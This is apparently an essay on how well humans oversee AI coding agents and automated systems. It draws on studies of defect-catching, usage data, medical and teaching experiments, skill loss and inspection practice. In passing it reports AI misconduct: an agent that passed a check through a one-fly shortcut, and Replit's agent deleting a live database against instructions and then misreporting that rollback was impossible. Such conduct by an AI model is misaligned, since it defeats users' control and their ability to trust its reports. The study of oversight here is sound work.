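Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so this doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed. Programming skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

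Participants did nothing beyond the required check in only six of the 71 cases, but many of the extra checks couldn't have found the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

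In 23 cases, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 cases they tested something the task specifically required, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. People recognised the problem in 30 of those 35 cases, so they usually understood the evidence once they had it. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect, they never produced evidence of it.

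Writing a good scenario takes the same kind of thought, but a team has to think of refunds only once rather than at every review.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they targeted their checks better rather than checking more often. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed to go well suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". At work, people seldom get feedback like this on silent defects.

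The 39% shouldn't be taken as a general catch rate. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of defects would have given a different average. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in two tasks out of three. Programmers wouldn't keep using an agent that unreliable at work, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so they might do worse there. But they also have more reason to care at work. One participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

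### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

On average, people did not look harder after seeing the agent fail, contrary to what Dissanayake and colleagues expected. They caught about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

A single success may have been enough to undo the warning effect of a visible failure, though. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after the failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

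Those 11 cases come from only six people. If they had caught three more defects in total, their rate would have been 36%, close to everyone else's. The difference just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.046), but it was one of many comparisons in the study, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The result fits the older finding that trust drops after a fault and then recovers, although a one-hour laboratory study can't show how quickly trust changes over months.

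Before the experiment, the same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they didn't go through much of what a coding agent did "unless it is not working", which resembles score monitoring, although there was no score to watch. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found something similar among 17 developers who use agents at work. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. But they also did a good deal of oversight before the agent wrote anything, restricting what it could do and working out a plan with it. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, so their habits may not be typical.

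### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Usage records can show how common such habits are, which interviews can't. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions.

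More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. New users can refuse an action they dislike when the agent asks for approval, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less.

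The same figures could also reflect a loss of scrutiny. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that some of the shift in approvals may reflect people changing a default setting. People who complete 750 sessions in a few months may also have worked differently from the start.

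The data can't show whether users catch an agent's mistakes, because they include interruptions but not the mistakes that should have caused them. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 of 100 turns, and its user interrupts 9 times. The interruption rate would be 9% whether she caught both mistakes or neither. To find out, someone would have to identify the mistakes independently and count how many she stopped.

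Newer data slightly support the active reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users whom a Claude model rated as experts in the task delegated more. Each of their prompts led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often.

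These results look like informed delegation partly because of how expertise and success were measured. The model rated people's expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so careful overseers were more likely to count as experts. It also judged success from the transcript. The strictest measure required evidence such as passing tests, but a session that ended with an undetected defect could still easily have counted as a success.

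The February study measured how long people had used the agent but not their programming skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience using agents did not. This is a reason to doubt that practice with an agent makes people better at overseeing it, though a study of 36 participants is too small to rule that out.

### The case against approving every action

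Anthropic argues from its usage data that regulators shouldn't require people to approve each action an agent takes. It says such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably harmless. So Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

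An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and it does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this test. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so developers on their own machines are probably more careful. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

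This is strong evidence against one kind of direct inspection, in which people judge single commands dozens of times a day while trying to do something else. It is much weaker evidence against reading a finished change. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests they pay more attention to plans than to commands, though some may have changed their minds about what they wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

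The other half of the argument, that users can still intervene after switching off permission requests, remains untested. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with these requests off. Anthropic could have tested the claim by planting dangerous commands in those sessions too and counting how many the users interrupted.

### Physicians with a failing aid

An overseer may also need to notice when a system gets worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students an AI aid for classifying heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers said that the aid had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in steps over 40 recordings, from 90% in the first ten to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

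Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They resisted the AI's influence to some extent, since they scored higher than the AI in every block after the first, but they would have done better without it. Half of them classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first answers did not decline.

In the last block, the aid was wrong every time, and the picture on the screen didn't match the sound. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

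Schlicker and colleagues expected people who formed their own view first to be better at overruling the AI. In the last block, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The people who formed their own view first had lost confidence in their judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure, so they may have doubted themselves when they disagreed with it.

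Forming a view first may still help. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI model when they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds. Experience may also help, although it made no difference in the heart-sound study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%.

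People do sometimes notice errors. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 82% of participants said afterwards that they had detected mistakes by an AI model, as did 93% of those the researchers had warned about errors. But it is easier to notice that a system makes mistakes than that it makes more of them than before.

### Would a score have caught the malfunction?

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect such a malfunction, because they can use monitoring tools across many patients. This is a good argument for score monitoring. A monitoring tool can count disagreements between physicians and the aid, whereas a physician has to remember her own and decide each time who was right.

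If the tool has the true diagnoses, it needs very little data. An aid that is really 96% accurate gets six or fewer out of ten right less than once in 2,000 tries, so the second block alone would have given the malfunction away. But a true diagnosis may arrive weeks later, after further tests, or never. Schlicker and colleagues therefore mention tools that track things like the share of patients the aid calls abnormal. Their own materials show how such a tool could fail:

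| Block | Correct answers out of 10 | Truly abnormal | Called abnormal by the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the aid called every healthy heart abnormal and every abnormal heart healthy. The two kinds of error cancelled out, so the share of hearts it called abnormal matched the true share. Someone watching that number would have concluded that the aid was working again. The researchers chose this pattern of errors, and a real malfunction would often produce more of one kind of error than the other. For example, an aid that stopped detecting murmurs would call fewer patients abnormal, and someone watching the same number might then notice the problem quickly.

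### Teachers correcting a colleague or an algorithm

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people check an AI model's work less carefully than a person's, which none of the experiments above shows. The researchers gave each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the other half that an algorithm had.

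Goulas and colleagues compared teachers who thought a proposed mark came from a colleague with teachers who thought it came from an algorithm. When the proposed mark was too harsh, the first group ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and the second group 1.6 points. The second group's average distance was therefore about 14% larger, though the study reports 22%, based on a regression that puts the difference at 0.3 points. When the proposed mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

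Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the most likely to leave a harsh AI mark unchanged. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people take an algorithm's strictness as a sign of competence.

If software reviewers react the same way, they may question a judge model more when it passes a run than when it fails one. That would be safer than the reverse, since false passes do more harm than false fails. But marking a pupil's work is very different from reviewing software, and each teacher marked only one exercise, as part of a survey.

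The 1.4-point gap under the human label matters just as much for oversight. The mark was three points too low, and teachers could have found the fair mark by counting the correct answers and doubling the total. Yet even when they thought a colleague had given the wrong mark, they ended up, on average, about halfway between the two. Replacing the algorithm with a person would have removed only a small part of the problem.

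### One fly in place of the group

The closest case to score-only oversight comes from a biology laboratory. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork with a team that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to analyse recordings of fruit flies and compare how fast they moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group.

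The agent's answer fell within the margin the team had set, so it passed. The researchers found out that the agent had used one fly to represent all the flies only when they went through its steps. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies move at 8, 10, 11, 12 and 14 millimetres a second. The average is 11, so an agent that looks only at the third fly will get the right answer. If it picks the fifth fly in the next recording, it will answer 14 and probably fail. Testing on more recordings, rather than rerunning the same one, would therefore very likely have exposed this shortcut. The team found it with a single recording because someone looked at how the agent had worked.

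Another fault in the same laboratory would be harder to catch, whether by testing or by reading the code. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this attaches every label to the wrong frame. The program still runs without errors and produces a normal-looking graph. A test with known labels might catch the shift if its margin were tight enough, and someone reading the code might catch it if she thought to check the numbering.

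Reading an agent's steps can also take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A person with a list and a map could answer the question faster than they could read the system's 7,230-word log.

### People who see only a score

In nearly all of this research, the overseer could look at the work. The programmers had the code, the physicians had the recordings, the teachers had the pupil's answers, and the users in Anthropic's records could open any file. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly describe research on human oversight as mostly either conceptual or made up of controlled tasks in which people check outputs. No published experiment seems to have given people only an aggregate score and measured which failures they caught.

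Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers have had little reason to measure how well overseers perform, because they judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter.

All 71 silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the checks, so a person who saw only the checks would have caught none of them. Reading and testing the code caught 28 of them. But the researchers deliberately limited those checks, and a factory with a scenario about refunds would have caught the billing fault every time.

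How the two methods compare therefore depends on how many faults the scenarios miss. Suppose a program has 100 faults and its scenarios expose 80 of them. Someone who acts on every failure catches those 80. A reviewer who catches 39% of all faults would find 39, including about 8 of the 20 that the scenarios missed. She may well find fewer of those 20, since faults that a good set of scenarios misses are probably harder to spot.

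It's less clear how people would respond when the score does move. In *Looks Fine to Me*, visible failures were failed checks with explanations attached. A satisfaction score that slips from 97% to 95% is much easier to dismiss as chance, and none of these studies tested whether people would look into it. The heart-sound experiment doesn't show that they wouldn't, because its participants had no score to watch. A chart of the aid's accuracy would have shown them within seconds what most of them missed.

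There is also no direct evidence that people who watch scores grow careless over time. The closest comparison is the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, but they had to keep answering requests, which someone watching a score doesn't. A program can also monitor the score and raise an alarm, without the lapses in attention that a person might have. People's attention then matters mostly when they choose the threshold and decide how to respond to an alarm.

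An experiment could settle some of this by showing one group of programmers the code and another only the score, with the same faults planted for both. It would have to be large, because realistic faults are rare. By the usual formula, a study with an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 39% from one of 20% would need about 86 faults per group. If one change in 100 is faulty, that means 8,600 changes per group, which would take 36 programmers about five weeks at ten changes a day each.

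## Whether people who watch scores can still diagnose and intervene

When a score falls, a team that has never read its code needs AI to do much of the work of finding and fixing the cause. The team's control over the software therefore depends partly on how well its members can check what the AI tells them.

### From the alarm to the repair

Suppose agents make 40 changes to the access-removal software overnight, and its satisfaction score falls from 97% to 88%. The engineer on duty has never read the code. An ordinary program can raise the alarm, but a judge model produces the verdicts behind the score. She can check some of those verdicts by opening failed trajectories, which takes no programming skill. In most of the trajectories she opens, Priya has moved from finance to sales but can still open the finance folder, so the alarm is genuine.

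The engineer can also find the change responsible without reading any code. She runs the transfer scenario on the version halfway through the 40 changes, sees which half contains the fault, and divides that half again. Programmers call this bisection, and six rounds are enough because 2⁶ is 64. If the fault appears in only one run in ten, 60 runs of a faulty version will miss it about 0.2% of the time (0.9⁶⁰). At 3,000 runs an hour, the whole search takes about seven minutes. An agent can set it up, and she can repeat it if she doubts the result. Bisection helps less if the change is a 10,000-line rewrite. It doesn't work if the fault has an outside cause, such as a change Google made to Drive, because the old versions then fail too.

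The engineer depends on AI most when she needs to know why the change caused the fault. An agent might report that Okta sometimes sends the message that Priya has joined her new team before the message that she has left the old one, and that the new code ignores the second message. The engineer can't judge this from the code, but she can test it. If the agent is right, the fault should appear whenever the simulated Okta sends the messages in that order, and disappear when it doesn't. She can reasonably act on an explanation that passes such a test. If the agent blames "a rare timing issue" without predicting when the fault will appear, she can't test the explanation and would have to take it on trust.

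A careful team will often stop the software before diagnosing the problem, but the engineer first needs to know what stopping it would do. If she switches it off, people who leave their jobs that afternoon will keep their accounts unless someone closes them by hand. An agent can estimate how many people each choice affects, and she can check a few of its figures against customers' records, but the company still has to decide which risk it prefers.

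Agents can write the repair, but a person may have to decide what the software should do, such as whether Priya keeps access to the finance folder for a week to hand over her work. If a bad repair would do little harm and the team could easily undo it, nobody needs to read it. If the software controls access, a competent programmer probably should read the repair, which is much less work than reading all 40 changes.

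A score that returns to 97% is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the agents kept working until the score recovered. Testing new transfer scenarios and checking a few real accounts would be better evidence. An AI model can write the scenarios, preferably without being told what the repair was.

She can therefore deal with many faults in code she has never read. She runs into trouble when the agents can't find the cause, as Dex Horthy's team did after four months without looking at its code.

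### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this difficulty in industrial plants. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they can't think how to automate. Operators then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, so they handle the hardest cases with the least practice.

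An operator needs manual skill to take over, and that skill deteriorates without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots and overcorrects, and can't easily tell whether the readings reflect a fault in the plant or their own clumsiness. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

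To diagnose a fault, an operator needs to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it poorly if they seldom use it. She mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. StrongDM's factory may have had the same advantage, since some of its founders had spent over twenty years building reliable systems by hand.

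An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Coding agents could similarly hide a fault if they patch each symptom as it appears, keeping the score high while the code becomes harder to repair.

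Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Her paper is a short argument supported by few experiments, and she was considering processes that can go out of control in minutes. She also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A software team that can safely restore yesterday's version may have days to study a fault, so her argument applies most strongly to teams without that option.

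### Evidence on learning and losing skills

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

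The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions, which matter most for intervention, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read code during the tasks, but people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

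Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
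| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who relied on the assistant for debugging learned the least, which suggests that an engineer who handles every alarm that way may also learn less. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who were already struggling may have asked for more help.

The experiment shows that people can complete a task with AI without learning much from it, but not that experienced programmers lose what they already know. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents likewise let students finish tasks without understanding the code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which AI improves people's work while they use it but leaves their later unassisted ability flat or lower. It does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning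 at scale.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors lose existing skill after they start using AI. The 19 doctors worked at four Polish centres and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on only on certain days. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

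The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods.

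A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before and 30.0% after. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error appears to rule out a decline as steep as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

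Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's researchers, suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A temporary effect would still matter to someone overseeing agents, because she would have to take over while still routinely relying on them.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that doctors at one Japanese centre also maintained their adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI over three years. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer less than half as often in examinations with AI as in those without. It suggests that the tool distracts them with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients examined with AI may have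 differed from those examined without it. If the letter is right, a hospital that watched only the adenoma detection rate would have seen good results while its doctors were missing cancers.

The longest exposure to automation was among accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, which found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost the system. The study covers one group, but a decade is a more realistic period for losing a skill than three months.

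### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem, and so lose the abilities that supervision requires. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents could also learn to write smooth reports.

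The evidence supports part of this. Programmers who hand over the work learn less, and the accountants forgot things they had once known. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experts lose skill. But all these people were using automation to help with their own work. Supervising an agent is different, and it can include a good deal of practice. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the gap between the two groups was smallest in code reading, which both had done, and the two people who questioned the AI about its code did very well. Code reviewers also learn about the code they review.

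So the danger probably comes from no longer doing or examining the work, whether or not someone is called an overseer. An engineer who reads some of the agents' code every week practices the skill she will need, while someone who watches only a score gets almost no practice. No experiment has yet compared the two.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise. Programming offers a better example of successful adaptation.

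### Machine code and compilers

Few programmers today can write machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Most write in languages such as Python or C and leave the translation to other programs, such as compilers. Hardly any of them read the result, but few people think they have lost control of their software.

Compilers are predictable. A programming language's definition specifies what nearly every statement means, and the same compiler with the same settings normally produces the same instructions from the same code. When a program goes wrong, the programmer can almost always find the mistake in the code she wrote. Compilers do have bugs, but millions of people use the same few compilers, so someone will probably find and report a bug. Compiler engineers and security researchers can still read machine code, and when one of them fixes a bug, it helps everyone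 who uses that compiler.

Coding agents don't meet these conditions well. A seed of two English sentences leaves most of the program's behaviour unspecified, and two agents given the same seed will write different programs. If Maria's Slack session stays open after she leaves, the engineer can't find the fault by rereading the seed, because it doesn't mention sessions. A more exact specification would help, and formal proof can bring critical parts close to the compiler's standard. The finished code is also much more predictable than the agent that wrote it, but the team has chosen not to read the code.

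Plenty of people can still read code, so a team can hire one of them when something goes wrong. But that programmer would have to learn a codebase that no human has ever read, whereas an expert in machine code can apply the same knowledge to any compiled program. There may also be fewer such programmers if newcomers learn as little as the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study did. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, like pilots who practice flying by hand. This practice costs money, and each company has a reason to hope that others will pay for it.

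AI agents may become the experts who keep the skill of diagnosing faults. They already find many faults faster than people can, and a second agent can check the first one's diagnosis. This is probably the strongest reason to expect that people who watch scores will cope. The check works less well if both agents share a mistaken assumption.

### When the team can simply go back

A team can often avoid diagnosis, at least for a while, by rolling back to an earlier version of the software. If yesterday's version worked, the engineer can restore it in minutes and let the agents look for the cause afterwards. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and a factory can likewise roll back automatically when the score falls. Anyone who can roll back quickly and safely has a good deal of control, even without understanding the code.

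But the engineer needs a sound version to go back to. Microsoft's July defect didn't cause an outage until November, and restoring a version from months earlier can bring back security holes that later updates closed. The old version may also be unable to read data that the new one has changed, for example if it has stored every employee's team in a new format.

Rolling back the code also doesn't undo what the software has already done. If Priya copied the payroll file while she still had access, she will still have her copy after the rollback. Nor does a rollback reverse payments or recall emails. Mitchell and colleagues list exposing private data and making unauthorised financial transactions among the things agents might do. After a leak, the company has to find out who kept access, for how long and what they opened. An agent can find this in the logs only if the software recorded it.

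An engineer who relies on an agent may also not know that she can undo what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite a case from July 2025, in which Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one anyway and got his data back.

Some failures happen too fast for anyone to respond. For these, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. A software team can often take the milder course of limiting what the agents and their programs may do. For instance, it can keep deleted files for thirty days or have a person approve large payments.

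### Liability, disclosure and contracts

If nobody understands a failure, it is also hard to say who should answer for it. Stanford Law School's article on StrongDM considers an access-management system that fails because of a subtle error no human saw. The blame could fall on the engineers who designed the software factory, the company whose model wrote the code or the company that sold the product. According to the article, product liability, professional licensing and warranties developed without this kind of software in mind.

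The article somewhat overstates this gap. A seller generally owes its customers what the contract promised, however it produced the software. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, also makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they weren't careless. But it compensates only individuals, so it wouldn't help a company whose payroll file leaked. That company might have to argue that the seller was negligent, and there is no settled view of how much reading or testing a careful software factory would do.

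Disclosure doesn't help customers much yet. A seller can truthfully tell them that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against copies of their services, and that the score passed its threshold, but most buyers can't evaluate this information. There is no established audit for such software, and procurement checklists don't cover whether the agents that wrote the code share blind spots with those that tested it.

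According to Stanford Law School's article, companies still sell software "AS IS", with disclaimers that date from when people wrote and reviewed it. A confident seller could offer a warranty tied to its scenarios or to the accuracy of its simulated services. The article identifies no seller that has, and explains that insurers have no category for such software and investors would see a warranty as voluntary liability. Buyers therefore bear much of the risk of a process they can't assess.

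Inside the company, blame may fall on whoever was watching. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators made serious mistakes, but they thought the valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

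The Uber crash in Tempe fits the idea less well. Prosecutors charged the operator and not the company, although its managers had cut back their own checks. But the operator would have had time to respond if she had been watching the road, so she had some control and didn't use it.

An engineer who designs a software factory, chooses its test scenarios and decides that nobody will read the code can fairly be held responsible for the result. Her successor is in a weaker position to answer for it. Suppose he inherits the dashboard and has to approve a release every morning, but he can't read the code and nobody has told him that the scenarios leave out contractors. One morning he approves a release that scored 97%. A month later, a former contractor steals customer records through an account that should have been closed. The successor did approve the release, but a fair investigation would also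 examine who gave him the job and what he could have found out before he approved it.

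## Keeping inspection effective when only some of the work is read

A team can read some of the agents' work and watch scores for the rest, as a middle course between reading every change and approving releases from a dashboard. The team then has to decide what to read, how much to read, and when to go back to reading everything. Manufacturers have faced the same decisions for about a century because they can't measure every part they make.

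### Deming's advice on inspection

A team that wants to stop reading code could quote W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese managers in the 1950s. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012) discusses the third of his 14 points for managers, which begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". Deming argued that inspection comes too late, because the product is already good or bad by then. He wanted managers to improve the process until it stopped making faulty parts.

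Deming wanted managers to keep measuring. In one version of his point, from University of Oslo lecture notes, they should require statistical evidence that quality is built in, from suppliers and from their own factories. Hunter adds in *Inspection is too late* that inspection data are still useful for noticing when a process has gone out of control.

The advice therefore assumes that the process has a roughly constant fault rate and that the measurement doesn't depend on the process. A gauge gives a bolt's diameter whichever machine made it. A satisfaction score is less independent, because the agents revise the code until the score rises and the judge model may make the same mistakes they do.

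Deming also allowed exceptions. According to Baudin, he accepted that nobody knew how to build quality into the making of integrated circuits, and he listed a bank's calculations among the activities where mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable". Removing a former employee's access is probably another such activity. Even the car makers that followed his advice in the 1980s kept inspecting, mainly to control and learn about the process and less to filter out bad parts.

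For a stable process with a known fault rate, Deming recommended checking everything if that rate is higher than the cost of one check divided by the cost of a missed fault, and checking nothing if it is lower. In the earlier example of a 10-minute check and a 50-hour repair, the dividing line is one fault in 300. Papadakis applied this rule to several manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that it saved money. In several of them, though, the process never became good enough for inspection to stop.

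Sampling a batch adds nothing when the fault rate is constant and known, because every item outside the sample has the same chance of being faulty as before. Sampling is worthwhile when the rate may have changed, as is usual with AI agents.

### Switching rules

Manufacturers have a standard method for this, called acceptance sampling. A buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough faulty items. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the method to tables that the American armed forces developed during the Second World War. The current international version is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also known as ISO 2859-1.

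The method has three levels of inspection. Tightened inspection is harder for a lot to pass than normal inspection, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows when an inspector must move between them:

| Current level | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two lots out of five or fewer in a row fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | Five lots in a row pass | Normal |
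| Tightened | Five lots fail | Stop sampling inspection |
| Normal | The supplier builds up a good enough record | Reduced |
| Reduced | One lot fails | Normal |

The American forerunner of the standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), has similar rules. To earn reduced inspection, a supplier needs at least ten accepted lots in a row, few faulty items in the samples and steady production. After five failures on tightened inspection, acceptance stops until the supplier has corrected the cause. The rules also apply separately to each class of defect, so a clean record on scratches doesn't relax the checks for dangerous faults.

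The new edition of ISO 2859-1 goes further in rewarding good suppliers by adding skip-lot inspection, in which some lots go through without sampling (Vandenbemden, 2026, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*).

Under such rules, inspectors check a good supplier less, as people tend to do anyway, but they also have to check more after a failure, whether or not anyone feels suspicious. The rules work only if companies follow them. A companion ISO standard from 1985, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995), says companies often don't apply the switching rules "for a variety of reasons or excuses", including that "our" product is special.

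### Whether AI agents meet the conditions

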